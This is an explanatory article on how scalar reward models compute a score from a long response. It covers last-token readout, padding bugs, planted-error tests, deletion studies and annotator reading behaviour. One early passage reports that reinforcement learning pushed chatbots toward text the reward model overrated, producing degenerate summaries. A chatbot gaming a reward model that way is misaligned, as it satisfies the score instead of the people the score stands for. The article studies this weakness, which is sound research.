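# Where in a long response a reward model's verdict is formed

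## How a reward model turns a long response into one number

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to grade text instead of writing it. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the score. A higher score means that people, or an AI system standing in for them, are more likely to prefer the response. Developers train the model on preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one labeled better (the chosen response) and the other worse (the rejected response). Reward models are a core part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train chatbots to give answers that people like.

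Researchers use the score to rank responses, and they assess a reward model by how often its ranking agrees with the labels. Developers also use it for best-of-n selection, in which a chatbot writes n answers to one prompt and the software keeps the answer with the highest score. The main use, according to Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, is reinforcement learning. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, write the quantity that this training maximises as

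R = r − β · KL

where r is the score, KL measures how far the chatbot has drifted from its starting point, and β sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose a 900-token answer about a medicine gives a wrong dose at token 450 but is otherwise sound. If the error doesn't lower the score, best-of-n selection is as likely to keep this answer as a correct one, and reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot towards both. The drift penalty doesn't correct this, because it measures how far the chatbot has moved from its earlier version and doesn't check facts. Training can also push a chatbot towards text that the reward model overrates. In two runs with their smallest models (1 billion parameters), Huang and colleagues obtained higher reward, but a GPT judge preferred the resulting summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. Some of the summaries ran whole sentences together without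 spaces.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector instead of replacing it, so the vector is a running total, called the residual stream. Its value at one token after one layer is called a hidden state. In an ordinary language model, as McCormick (2025) describes it, the vector starts by representing the current word and ends up resembling the next one.

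The hidden states of a response form a grid. One axis is a token's position in the text, and the other is depth, the number of layers that have processed it. Hugging Face's Transformers library, which open reward models are usually built on, can output this grid as one set of vectors for the starting values and one more for each layer. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, an open reward model that Nadaf (2026) analysed in *reward-lens*, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. An input of 1,000 tokens therefore produces 33,000 hidden states, and the model computes its score from only one of them.

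Attention in these models is causal, so the hidden states at token 400 depend only on tokens 1 to 400. If the text at token 600 retracts a claim made at token 400, only the states from token 600 onwards can combine the claim with its retraction. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole response, which is why the standard design computes the score from it, although some designs pool the states of many tokens.

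The last token can draw on the whole response, but it doesn't necessarily give every part much weight. At each attention step, a token takes a weighted average over the tokens it can attend to, with weights that sum to one. The model computes these weights separately for each text, so a passage in the middle may get a large share or almost none. Information can also reach the last token in stages. In an early layer, a full stop might collect information from its sentence, and in a later layer the last token might draw on the full stop. The wrong dose at token 450 can affect the score directly or through intermediate tokens like this, but only if some chain of attention steps links it to the last token.

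### From the last hidden state to a score

The final step is simple arithmetic. A small layer called the reward head multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

r = w · h_last + b

Here h_last is the hidden state of the last token after the last layer, w is a vector of the same length (the reward direction), and b is a constant. For a model of this size, w holds only 4,096 values, as McCormick notes of such classifiers. The constant b shifts every score by the same amount, and Huang and colleagues set it so that the reference summaries in their data had an average score of zero.

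The score depends only on the part of h_last that lies along w. Two hidden states that differ only at right angles to w get the same score, however much they differ. So the last token's state could hold a trace of the wrong dose clear enough for another program to detect, without that trace affecting the score.

Training sets w and the weights of the language model together. The usual method rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for turning the strengths of two competitors into the odds that one beats the other. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Give each response i a positive strength p_i, and let the probability that i beats j be p_i / (p_i + p_j). Write each strength as e^r, where r is the score, and divide top and bottom by the strength of i. The result depends on the difference between the scores alone:

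P(chosen beats rejected) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

If the chosen response scores 3.2 and the rejected one 2.0, the gap is 1.2. Since e^−1.2 is about 0.30, the probability is 1/1.30, or 77%. Scores of −5.0 and −6.2 imply the same 77%, so a single score means little without another for comparison. A gap of 0.1 implies 52.5%, which is close to even odds. If correcting the wrong dose raised the score by only 0.1, the reward model would barely distinguish the right dose from the wrong one.

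These percentages are the model's predictions, and actual preferences can differ. Huang and colleagues found that the accuracy of their reward models rose with the score gap but did not match the predicted percentages well.

The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability in the formula. At a gap of 1.2 the loss is 0.26, or 1.46 if the labels are reversed. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss, and each pair's pull equals one minus the probability, which is 0.23 at a gap of 1.2 and 0.05 at a gap of 3. Errors in the middle of a response can therefore go undetected, because the label applies to the whole response and doesn't identify what was wrong. Suppose a rejected response contains a wrong dose and ends with a rude sentence. Once the model penalises the rudeness enough to open a gap of 3, the pair does little more to train it to detect the wrong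 dose.

The loss uses only two numbers from the model, the scores read at the last tokens of the chosen and rejected responses. Training still reaches the middle of a response, because adjustments flow backwards through the same attention steps that carried information forwards. But it shapes the states at token 450 only so far as they help separate chosen from rejected responses at the last token. Nothing in the loss requires those states to encode that the dose there is wrong. The last layer's output at token 450 doesn't affect the score, because no later step uses it. In standard models, applying the reward head to that output produces numbers that Nikulkov describes as noise.

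Other kinds of reward model are trained at many points in the response. Lambert describes outcome reward models, which learn to predict after every token whether the final answer will be correct, and process reward models, which learn from a separate label for each step of the reasoning. Only the step labels mark where a mistake is. An outcome model is trained with a single label, correct or incorrect, copied onto every token, so a faulty step is labeled correct if the solution still reaches the right answer.

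### Finding the last token in practice

Widely used software has made mistakes in reading the last token. Responses normally end with a special end-of-sequence token, which developers intend the model to read. To process several responses at once, the software stacks them as rows of equal length, filling the shorter rows with padding tokens on the left or right. It then has to find where each response ends. According to Hugging Face's documentation, its GPT-2 classifier uses the last non-padding token in each row. *Reward Usages*, part of the documentation for vLLM, a program for running models at scale, likewise gives the last token as the default for models that vLLM automatically converts into scorers.

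An older rule found the index of the last real token by counting the real tokens and subtracting one. That works when the padding is on the right. But with 900 real tokens and 100 padding tokens on the left, the rule picks the token 100 positions before the end of the response, without raising an error. Rocketknight1 replaced the faulty calculation across the Transformers library in early 2025, in *Fix how we compute the final non-padding token for ForSequenceClassification models*. One model class kept the old rule until June 2026, when Sun corrected it in *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* and described the earlier outputs as "silently wrong". The sample code in Lambert's book uses the same count, so it also works only with padding on the right.

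Huang and colleagues report the reward head's value at each token of one summary, which ends with the words "leave me alone?". At the end-of-sequence token, where the score should be read, the value is 0.65. It is 0.24 at the question mark, −1.83 at "alone" and −3.93 at "me". Reading the score three tokens early would lower it by more than four points, several times the gap that implies a 77% preference.

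A common shortcut, using the end-of-sequence token as the padding token, can cause the score to be read one token too early. The reward-model trainer in TRL, Hugging Face's library for training on preferences, does this when no padding token exists, according to its *reward trainer* settings. A rule that skips padding then also skips the end-of-sequence token and reads the score at the last word or punctuation mark. This is harmless if the software did the same throughout training, because the model has learned to put its score there, but it causes problems when training and scoring differ. The shortcut may also prevent the chatbot from ever learning to stop, which is why Huang and colleagues advise against it.

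Long responses may also be truncated, or cut off at a length limit. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* reports this problem in a tool for testing reward models. In a printed batch of five inputs to one Mistral-based reward model, two had been cut off and the software had not restored the end-of-sequence (EOS) token, so the score came from the point of the cut. Huang and colleagues write, "Without an EOS token, the completion's reward is undefined." In reinforcement learning, they give such responses a fixed −1 instead of a score. By default, TRL's trainer avoids truncation by dropping any pair in which either response exceeds 1,024 tokens, so a model trained this way never learns from longer responses.

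Even with the right token, scores carry some noise. Interconnects found that one model's agreement with a set of preference labels moved from 42.9% to 48.0% when only the batch size changed. Turning truncation off and padding on the left reduced the variation, but errors of 1 to 3 percentage points are still likely in most accuracy figures, according to the article. Huang and colleagues, who adjusted for padding correctly, measured an average difference of only 0.0005 between left and right padding in their largest model. If planting an error in a response changes the score slightly, the change is hard to interpret without knowing which of these situations applies. Experiments that feed in vectors instead of tokens need extra care, because Hugging Face's classifier cannot recognise padding in that form and takes the final entry of each row.

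### What it means for a verdict to form somewhere

Saying that the verdict "forms" at some place in a response can mean several very different things, as the answer about the wrong dose shows.

The hidden states at token 450, or shortly after it, may contain evidence of the error if they differ consistently between right and wrong doses. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the hidden states. A successful probe shows that the information is present there, but doesn't show whether the score depends on it.

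A reward model's design determines where it reads the score, so the only experiment needed is a check for the faults just described. A standard reward model reads the score at the last token after the last layer, for every response. In this sense the verdict forms at the last token, but we learn nothing about the dose from that.

A place in the response has influence if changing something there changes the score. To test this, a researcher can correct the dose and score the answer again, or leave the text alone and overwrite the hidden states at token 450 with those from a correct answer. Of these senses, influence matters most to anyone relying on the score, but a null result can mislead. If the answer states the wrong dose at token 450 and repeats it at token 700, correcting only one of them might leave the score just as low, even though the two together account for the penalty.

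Contribution and influence also differ inside the model. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, Nadaf can write the score as an exact sum of the constant, a term for the last token's starting vector, and a term for each attention step and each MLP at that token. A large term shows that a component pushed the total up or down, but removing the component would not necessarily change the score by that amount, since later layers depend on what earlier ones have added and may make up for the loss.

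Position and depth need to be separated in the same way, because "late" can refer to either. Nadaf's sum runs over layers at the last token only. If its largest terms came from the last few layers, that would be a finding about depth. The score could still depend entirely on token 450, because early layers could have carried the dose to the last token, where late layers turned it into a number. The MLP terms can't show whether this happened, since an MLP works on one token's vector at a time. Information from the middle of the response reaches the last token through attention, so a researcher has to vary the position as well as the layer to trace it.

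## Planted errors: does a mistake in the middle change the score?

The simplest way to test a passage's influence on the score is to change the passage and compare the scores. In a planted-error test, researchers insert a false or harmful passage at a chosen position in a response, and a similar but harmless passage at the same position in a copy. A reward model ranks the pair correctly if it gives the harmless version the higher score. If the error made no difference, the model would rank the pair correctly about half the time. Repeating the test at many positions shows whether accuracy depends on where the error is.

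As of December 2026, only one published test appears to have done this for a scalar reward model, the standard kind, which returns a single number. In *Long-form RewardBench*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) compared one such model with a generative judge, a language model that gives its verdict in writing. They call the comparison a needle-in-a-haystack test, after experiments in which a language model has to find one fact in a long document.

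### Building the pairs

Huang, He and colleagues took 100 instructions from their own benchmark of long answers and had Gemini 2.5 answer each one at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then inserted an error into one copy of each answer, either a false statement that GPT-4o wrote to suit the surrounding text or a phrase from a stock of harmful ones. The other copy received an accurate or harmless counterpart at the same place, because otherwise a reward model could have picked the right copy only because the insertion interrupted the text in the wrong one. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found that interruptions do affect generative judges. When they inserted true but irrelevant statements into a chatbot's reasoning, nearly all the judges became more likely to reject its final answer, and false statements had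 a stronger effect. Huang, He and colleagues left out reasoning tasks, because a false step would disrupt the logic of the text around it.

Errors were inserted at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens. An 8,000-token answer may have contained eight errors at once or yielded eight pairs with one error each. Huang, He and colleagues write that the rule keeps the density of inserted text constant, which suggests eight at once. But their total of 7,200 pairs fits one error per pair, since 100 instructions × (1 + 2 + … + 8) insertions × 2 types of error is 7,200. Putting all the errors into one copy would have given only 1,600 pairs.

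With one error per pair, the error makes up a smaller share of a longer answer. A 40-token error is 4% of a 1,000-token answer and 0.5% of an 8,000-token one, so any decline with length could be partly due to dilution. Adding errors in proportion to length would keep the density constant, but the test couldn't then isolate the effect of any one position.

### Results for the two models

The scalar model was Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the 32-layer model that Nadaf analysed. It was more accurate when the error was near the end of the response, and response length made little difference. The judge, GPT-4o, was more accurate when the error was at the beginning or end than when it was in the middle. It did relatively well on responses of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens and generally got worse as responses grew longer.

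On this evidence, the Skywork model is more likely to rank an answer correctly when the wrong dose comes at token 850 of 900 than at token 450. It may miss an error in the opening lines at least as often as one in the middle.

High accuracy in this test doesn't require a large effect on the score. The two copies are identical apart from the insertion, and a gap of 0.01 in the right direction counts as a correct ranking. In best-of-n selection, the candidates also differ in tone, length and layout, and any of these can outweigh a gap that small. A reward model could rank most of the test pairs correctly and still select answers with errors in the middle. To find out whether it would, researchers would need to measure how far each error lowers the score.

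### How far the result extends

Two models are a small sample, and in the benchmark's published ranking of 22 models, the Skywork model came 17th and GPT-4o came last. A newer Skywork scalar model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, came first with 74.9%, against 68.2% for the older one. But the ranking uses ordinary preference pairs, so it doesn't show whether the newer model has the same bias towards late errors.

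The number of pairs also limits precision. If each combination of length and position has 100 pairs, as the total suggests, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points. Small differences between neighbouring positions could be due to chance, but a steady rise towards the end is unlikely to be.

The kind of factual error may also vary with position, because GPT-4o wrote each one to fit the surrounding text. The last paragraphs of an answer often contain conclusions or recommendations, and a false statement there might be more obvious than a false detail halfway through. This concern applies less to the safety phrases, which came from a fixed set. Placing the same false statement at every position would be a cleaner test.

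Planted errors are probably easier to detect than natural ones. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots' naturally inaccurate answers with answers from chatbots instructed to make subtle factual mistakes. Reward models had more trouble with the natural errors. Skill at detecting planted errors may also be a poor predictor of success at best-of-n selection. *PRMBench* (2025) tested process reward models, which score each step of a solution, on maths solutions with planted mistakes. The models' skill at detecting the mistakes had almost no correlation (−0.05) with their skill at picking the best of eight solutions.

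Natural errors may, in one respect, be easier for a reward model to catch than planted ones. A chatbot that gets a dose wrong at token 450 may repeat it at token 700 or base later advice on it, which gives the reward model more to penalise. In the needle test, the rest of the answer is still correct.

### "Lost in the middle"

GPT-4o's weakness in the middle resembles an older finding about language models, known as "lost in the middle". In 2023, Liu and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models answered best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when the document was in the middle, according to Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*.

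The effect has since shrunk. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 documents, placing the answer at five positions and using 500 questions in each of four languages. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a far smaller model. Most models still did somewhat better when the answer was at either end. When DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before answering, their accuracy varied less with the answer's position.

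Some models favour the beginning and others the end, according to the review of earlier work in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026). *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) found a consistent penalty for the middle until the input filled about half of the context window, the most text a model can take in. As inputs approached the limit, accuracy was higher for material near the end. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, the base of the Skywork model, both accept about 128,000 tokens, so even an 8,000-token answer fills only a small part of the window. GPT-4o's dip in the middle fits the pattern for shorter inputs, but the Skywork model's late bias does not.

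Newer judges may be better at searching documents and still miss errors in the middle. A search question specifies what to find, but a judge has to notice errors without a hint. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) planted errors in financial documents and asked language models to find them. GPT-4o did best, with an F1 score (which balances missed errors against false alarms) of 48%, against 64% for human reviewers. The models did worse on longer documents, with the top score falling from about 60% on short industry reports to under 10% on bond prospectuses.

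### Why late errors might count for more

Huang, He and colleagues suggest that the scalar model's late bias comes from its training data. The two inputs in a preference pair start with the same prompt and differ only in the response, so training might lead the model to give more weight to the later part of its input. They did not test this idea, which could explain why a model gives little weight to the prompt but not why the end of a response should matter more than its middle. In an 8,000-token answer to a 100-token prompt, the two inputs can differ long before the middle of the answer. Studies that cut responses short also suggest that preference pairs often differ early on.

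Another possible explanation is the model's architecture. In *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, Zang (2025) trained a scalar reward model on HH-RLHF, a public set of preference pairs, and masked progressively more of each test input, starting from the front. Accuracy held steady at first and dropped sharply once the mask covered 80% of the input. Zang attributes this to causal attention, arguing that it prevents the model from using earlier tokens properly. But causal attention lets the last token attend to every earlier one. Masking from the front also removes the prompt first, and both inputs in a pair share the prompt, so we should expect some of the early steadiness from any reward model.

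Work on ordinary language models indirectly suggests that training explains the result better than architecture does. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives mathematically that causal transformers are less sensitive to the middle of their input than to either end, even before training. That predicts an advantage at both the beginning and the end, but the Skywork model showed one only at the end. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, found that the bias depends on what a model has to retrieve during training. Tasks that require information from far back produce a bias towards the beginning, tasks that depend mostly on recent information produce a bias towards the end, and a mixture produces both. Preference training could also produce a bias towards the end if the end of a response usually shows which response is better.

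Late errors may also be easier to detect because the model has more earlier text to check them against. In *PRMBench*, process reward models such as Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B gradually did better as the planted mistake came later in the solution, while commercial language models acting as critics did about equally well wherever it appeared. A process reward model scores the faulty step separately, so text after the mistake can't dilute its effect on that score.

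Alternatively, the scores may drift downwards over a solution, so that the model flags more of the later steps whether they are right or wrong. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) reports that process reward models tend to flag errors late, which would fit this explanation. The needle test avoids this problem by comparing two copies with insertions at the same position. But it can't separate the effect of earlier context from that of closeness to the end, because a late error has both more text before it and less after it. Researchers could separate the two by adding harmless text after the error, which moves the end further away without changing the earlier context.

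### Response length and training length

The Skywork model's insensitivity to length has a parallel among process reward models. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 1,236 samples of long reasoning in which human annotators had marked the faulty sections. Language models acting as critics did best on texts of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and markedly worse on texts of 4,000 to 7,000. Process reward models performed more consistently across lengths but worse overall. The best of them had an F1 score of 29%, against 41% for GPT-4 Turbo. The parallel is loose because these models score one section at a time and don't have to compress a whole response into one number.

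Huang, He and colleagues also tested whether reward models need long training examples. They generated 30,000 preference pairs, divided them into four groups by length, and trained scalar and generative models on each group. The scalar models had similar accuracy on the benchmark whichever group they were trained on, while the generative models tended to do better when trained on longer pairs. Dropping long pairs, as TRL's trainer does by default, may therefore have little effect on a scalar model's overall accuracy.

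This experiment measured overall accuracy and didn't vary the position of errors, so longer training pairs might still change which errors a model misses. Varying the position could also have tested the proposed explanation that the shared prompt causes the late bias. If it does, the bias should weaken when responses are longer and the prompt takes up less of each input.

The labels also make the training result less certain. Outside the reasoning category, GPT-4o scored the benchmark's responses and Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the resulting choices. The training pairs came from the same procedure. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* that such labels are potentially circular when the benchmark tests language models as judges. The needle test doesn't depend on these labels, because the researchers know which copy contains the error.

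Chen and colleagues instead used expert judgments of outputs that averaged about 9,250 tokens. With no scoring guide or reference answer, GPT-5.2 matched the experts 46% of the time and GLM-5.1 61%. Newer judges therefore still do poorly on long texts, although this benchmark doesn't show which parts of a text cause the errors.

### The gap on reasoning tasks

The needle test excludes reasoning tasks, where a single error in the middle can do the most damage because one wrong step can invalidate the rest of a proof. The main benchmark includes reasoning through pairs of correct and incorrect maths solutions that average about 6,000 tokens. Huang, He and colleagues summarise the results as about 70% accuracy for scalar models and over 90% for generative judges.

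Their individual results show a smaller gap. Only one judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, exceeded 90%. The other five ranged from 70.3% to 80.1%, and the 16 scalar models from 65.3% to 78.7%. On average, the judges led by about 7 points.

The researchers attribute the judges' lead to written reasoning, which lets a judge work through a solution before giving a verdict, whereas a scalar model must check everything in a single pass. The financial-document test supports this explanation, since turning on reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's F1 score from 27% to 43%.

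But the judges did better only when they saw both solutions together. When they scored each solution separately, as a scalar model always does, Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 90.2% to 64.9% and GPT-4o from 73.1% to 64.0%. Five of the six judges then did worse than the weakest scalar model in the ranking. Ties explain part of the drop, because judges often gave both solutions the same score and the benchmark counts a tie as an error. Seeing both solutions may also make the task easier, since a judge can check the step where the solutions diverge. A scalar model has to detect the wrong step without that comparison and carry the result to the last token.

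## Deleting parts of the response

Researchers can also find out which passages matter by deleting some of them. Some shorten the responses that a finished reward model scores, to see which parts that model uses. Others shorten the responses in the training data and train a new model on them, to see which parts are enough to teach a model people's preferences. The results seem to conflict. The first half of a response is often enough to tell the chosen one from the rejected one, yet trained models tend to react more strongly to text near the end.

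### Deletion at scoring time

In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested four reward models on solutions to maths problems. Three were process reward models: two Skywork-o1 models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model from the RLHFlow project. For these, the researchers used the score of the last step. The fourth, also from RLHFlow, was an outcome reward model, which estimates whether the solution is correct. None of the four is a standard scalar model trained on preference pairs.

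The problems came from five collections: GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH500, GaoKao-2023-En, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The researchers used the smaller Skywork model and 32 solutions per question. They deleted the question, the first half of the solution's steps, the last half, or every step except the boxed final answer, and measured how much the score rose or fell.

Deleting the question generally changed the score least, and leaving only the final answer changed it most. Deleting the last half of the steps often changed it more than deleting the first half. These changes are hard to interpret alone, because a deletion that lowers every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't change which candidate scores highest. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared the order of the candidates before and after each deletion, using Spearman's rank correlation, which equals 1 when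 two orders match exactly. The order changed least when they deleted the question and much more when they deleted the first half of the steps.

The most practical test was best-of-n selection, in which the reward model scored shortened versions of the candidate solutions and the researchers checked whether the top-ranked solution had the right answer. The table gives average accuracy over four of the collections (all but GaoKao), with n = 16 for the Skywork models and n = 8 for the RLHFlow models. The averages are recalculated from the individual results because two of the printed averages don't match those results.

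| Reward model | No selection | Complete text | Question deleted | First half deleted | Last half deleted | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork process, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.4 |
| Skywork process, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 66.4 | 65.5 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow process, 8B | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 30.8 | 29.7 | 23.2 |
| RLHFlow outcome, 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 24.0 |

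All three process models lost more accuracy when the researchers deleted the last half of the solutions than when they deleted the first half, but the outcome model, which is the closest of the four to a standard reward model, did not. Selecting among complete solutions raised accuracy by about 10 points, and more than 7 of those points remained whichever half the researchers deleted.

Some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance. With n = 8, the 1.5B Skywork model did better on MATH500 when the last half of each solution was deleted (87.0%) than when the solutions were complete (84.6%), and it is hard to see how the deletion could have helped.

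### Why a deletion can mislead

The last column of the table shows that deletion can understate how much a passage matters. The outcome model still provided most of its benefit without the question, but when Xu and colleagues paired the solutions with the wrong questions, selection did slightly worse than no selection. The model evidently uses the question when there is one. Changing the numbers in a question also moved the smaller Skywork model's scores more than deleting the question did.

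The same could be true of a passage in the middle of a response. Deleting the sentence about the dose might hardly change the score, because the answer still reads well without it, while changing the dose to a wrong one might lower the score considerably. Planting an error tests whether the model detects mistakes in a passage, which deletion can't do because it only tests whether the score depends on the passage being there.

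Deleting halves also can't isolate the middle. In the 900-token answer with a wrong dose at token 450, the error is at the boundary between the halves, and each deletion removes one end along with half the middle. Deleting only the middle third would be more informative, but Xu and colleagues didn't try this.

It makes sense for a reward model to depend more on the last half of a maths response, because that half contains the final answer, which *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) describes as the most direct determinant of reward in such tasks. A wrong number in step 2 also often reappears in step 8, so a model given only the later steps may still detect signs of the mistake, while a model given only the early steps can't detect a mistake that comes later. In an answer about a medicine, the last paragraph may neither contain the main answer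 nor reflect a wrong dose given in the middle.

The design of process reward models adds to the effect. They are trained to judge a solution up to a given step, so when the last half is deleted, the final score measures only whether the solution is sound so far. If the mistake is in the deleted half, a high score is correct.

Shortened text can also be unlike anything the model saw in training. Process models learn to score unfinished solutions, so this problem mainly affects them when the first half is deleted and the solution starts at, say, step 6. They still lost more from deletion of the last half, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain that result. For an outcome model trained on complete solutions, both versions may be unfamiliar.

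Experiments on ordinary language models show how large such side effects can be. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) added up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant filler to a model's input. Accuracy was 96–99% when the model could attend to the filler and 48–54% when a mask hid it. The masked tokens kept their position numbers, which created long gaps that had not occurred in the model's training. Zang's experiment, which masked a reward model's input from the front, may have the same problem. Deleting text and closing the gap avoids it, but replacing the text with blank space might not. In another test from the 2026 study, about 4,000 tokens of whitespace reduced a small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%.

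Editing a passage instead of deleting it keeps the response whole. *Factored Causal Representation Learning* replaces correct final answers with wrong ones, and vice versa, and records how often the score moves in the right direction. Researchers could make the same kind of edit to a claim in the middle of a response. This would be a planted-error test that also measures how much the score changes.

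### Shortened responses and preference-trained models

Two smaller studies gave shortened responses to reward models trained on preferences, and both found that the opening predicts much of the final score. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used ArmoRM, an open reward model, to score the first 100 tokens of chatbot responses and the full responses, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), which used a different reward model and only 50 prompts, the correlation rose from 0.51 after one block of tokens to 0.97 after three.

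Both results probably overstate how much the opening matters. Some responses in *InCo-DPO* had fewer than 100 tokens, so their two scores were identical. Pooling responses to many prompts can also raise a correlation, because some prompts tend to produce high scores for both the opening and the full response. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, the third block may have included most of the response.

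Software that scores a shortened response separately may add the usual end marker, after which the model has learned to produce a score. A value read halfway through a longer text has no such marker before it. This difference could reconcile the correlations with Nikulkov's finding that an ordinary reward model's values before the end of a response are largely incoherent.

### Deletion in the training data

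In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the tokens in each response. They used three public sets of preference pairs, then repeated the experiment on SHP, a set of responses written and ranked by people. They started from Gemma-2B-it, a small chatbot from Google, and used the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The table shows each model's accuracy (%) on RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models.

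| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork preferences | 75.85 | 75.88 | 76.35 | 70.00 | 69.92 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91 | 73.27 | 71.94 | 70.18 | 63.55 |
| RLHFlow preferences | 65.96 | 72.16 | 69.71 | 62.44 | 55.62 |
| SHP (human-written) | 70.08 | 70.56 | 69.89 | 68.82 | 67.12 |

Training on the first half of each response worked about as well as training on full responses, and sometimes better. Accuracy usually began to fall when the researchers kept a third or less. The SHP results suggest that this pattern doesn't arise only because language models write from left to right, with each opening shaping what follows. Qi and colleagues also trained a chatbot directly on shortened Skywork pairs, without a reward model. Its win rate against a standard opponent was 25.2% when trained on half of each response and 24.9%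 when trained on full responses.

The evidence that shorter training responses are better is weak. RewardBench has four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and the Skywork model trained on 40% of each response gained 11 points in Reasoning but lost 10 in Chat. Weighting the four categories equally reverses the order, with 75.9% for full responses and 75.2% for the 40% version. Reasoning accuracy also changes erratically as the training responses get shorter, from 81% at 40% of the text to 71% at 33% and 75% at 25%, which suggests that accuracy varies between training runs.

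The experiment did not include a model trained only on the second halves of responses. Such a model might do just as well, since tone, fluency and attention to the request usually run through a whole response. So the results show that the first half is often enough, but the second half may contain just as much information.

Length is another complication. Qi and colleagues kept a fixed share of each response, so one that was twice as long as its rival stayed twice as long. If people tend to prefer longer answers, a model can still learn this preference from the shortened pairs, even though a response's full length is only known at its end.

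Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and cut both responses in each pair after the same number of tokens. They had a chatbot finish each opening several times and scored the completed responses with ArmoRM. The average score gap between chosen and rejected openings appeared very early, grew as the openings got longer, and then levelled off. Because the reward model scored complete responses, unfamiliar inputs were less of a problem.

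They also cut only the longer response, to the length of the shorter one, and had a chatbot finish it. The ranking stayed the same in 91.4% to 98.5% of cases, depending on the chatbot and the data. Both results depend on ArmoRM's scores. If ArmoRM misses errors in the middle of responses, the gap could level off partly because later differences don't affect its scores.

The results for truthfulness are more worrying for someone checking a medicine dose. Qi and colleagues trained separate models on UltraFeedback's labels for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Accuracy on truthfulness was 85% with full responses, 81% with only the first fifth of each, and 64% with the first tenth. Most of a response's claims come after its first fifth, so cues in the opening must often be enough to predict which response was labeled more truthful. A model that learns those cues can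 fit most of the training pairs without learning to check facts in the middle.

These experiments used a 2-billion-parameter model and a test of mostly short responses. Huang and colleagues note that existing benchmarks mostly contain responses of tens to hundreds of tokens. The opening of an 8,000-token report may predict its quality less well than the opening of a short response does. Qi and colleagues themselves warn that training on shortened responses may improve test results while moving models further from what people value.

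### How far annotators read

The people who label preference pairs may not read every response to the end. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs from the "helpful" part of HH-RLHF, with three people judging each pair. Participants read the blurred text by moving a mouse over it, and the researchers counted a word as read if the mouse stayed on it for at least 160 milliseconds.

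Participants rarely skipped words at the start of a response, apart from the opening speaker label, and skipped more as it went on. They skipped an average of 22 words in the response they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. The researchers suggest that people often recognise the worse response early and stop reading it. The responses were short, averaging 142 words for chosen ones and 130 for rejected ones, and the sample excluded the longest items.

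Using the mouse slowed people down, and some complained about it, so they may have skipped more than they would in ordinary reading. Skipping didn't clearly make the labels worse. Pairs of annotators who agreed had read 58% of the words on average, compared with 57% for pairs who disagreed. Short words such as "the" account for some of the unread words, because readers pass over them quickly.

Even so, a label can't reflect an error that the annotator never read. If people skip the ends of 130-word responses, they may well skip larger parts of 900-token ones. Human labels would then contain more information about openings than about endings, and a model trained on them should, if anything, be less sensitive to the end. That makes it harder to explain why trained models are sensitive to late parts of a response. AI labels may not have the same weakness, although AI judges can miss errors in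 the middle of long texts.

### Why early differences and late sensitivity can coexist

The evidence for late sensitivity is limited. It comes mainly from the process models in Xu and colleagues' study, whose design favours late steps, and from one scalar model that ranked planted errors more accurately near the end. The outcome model showed no late sensitivity. The effect may therefore be specific to certain models and tasks.

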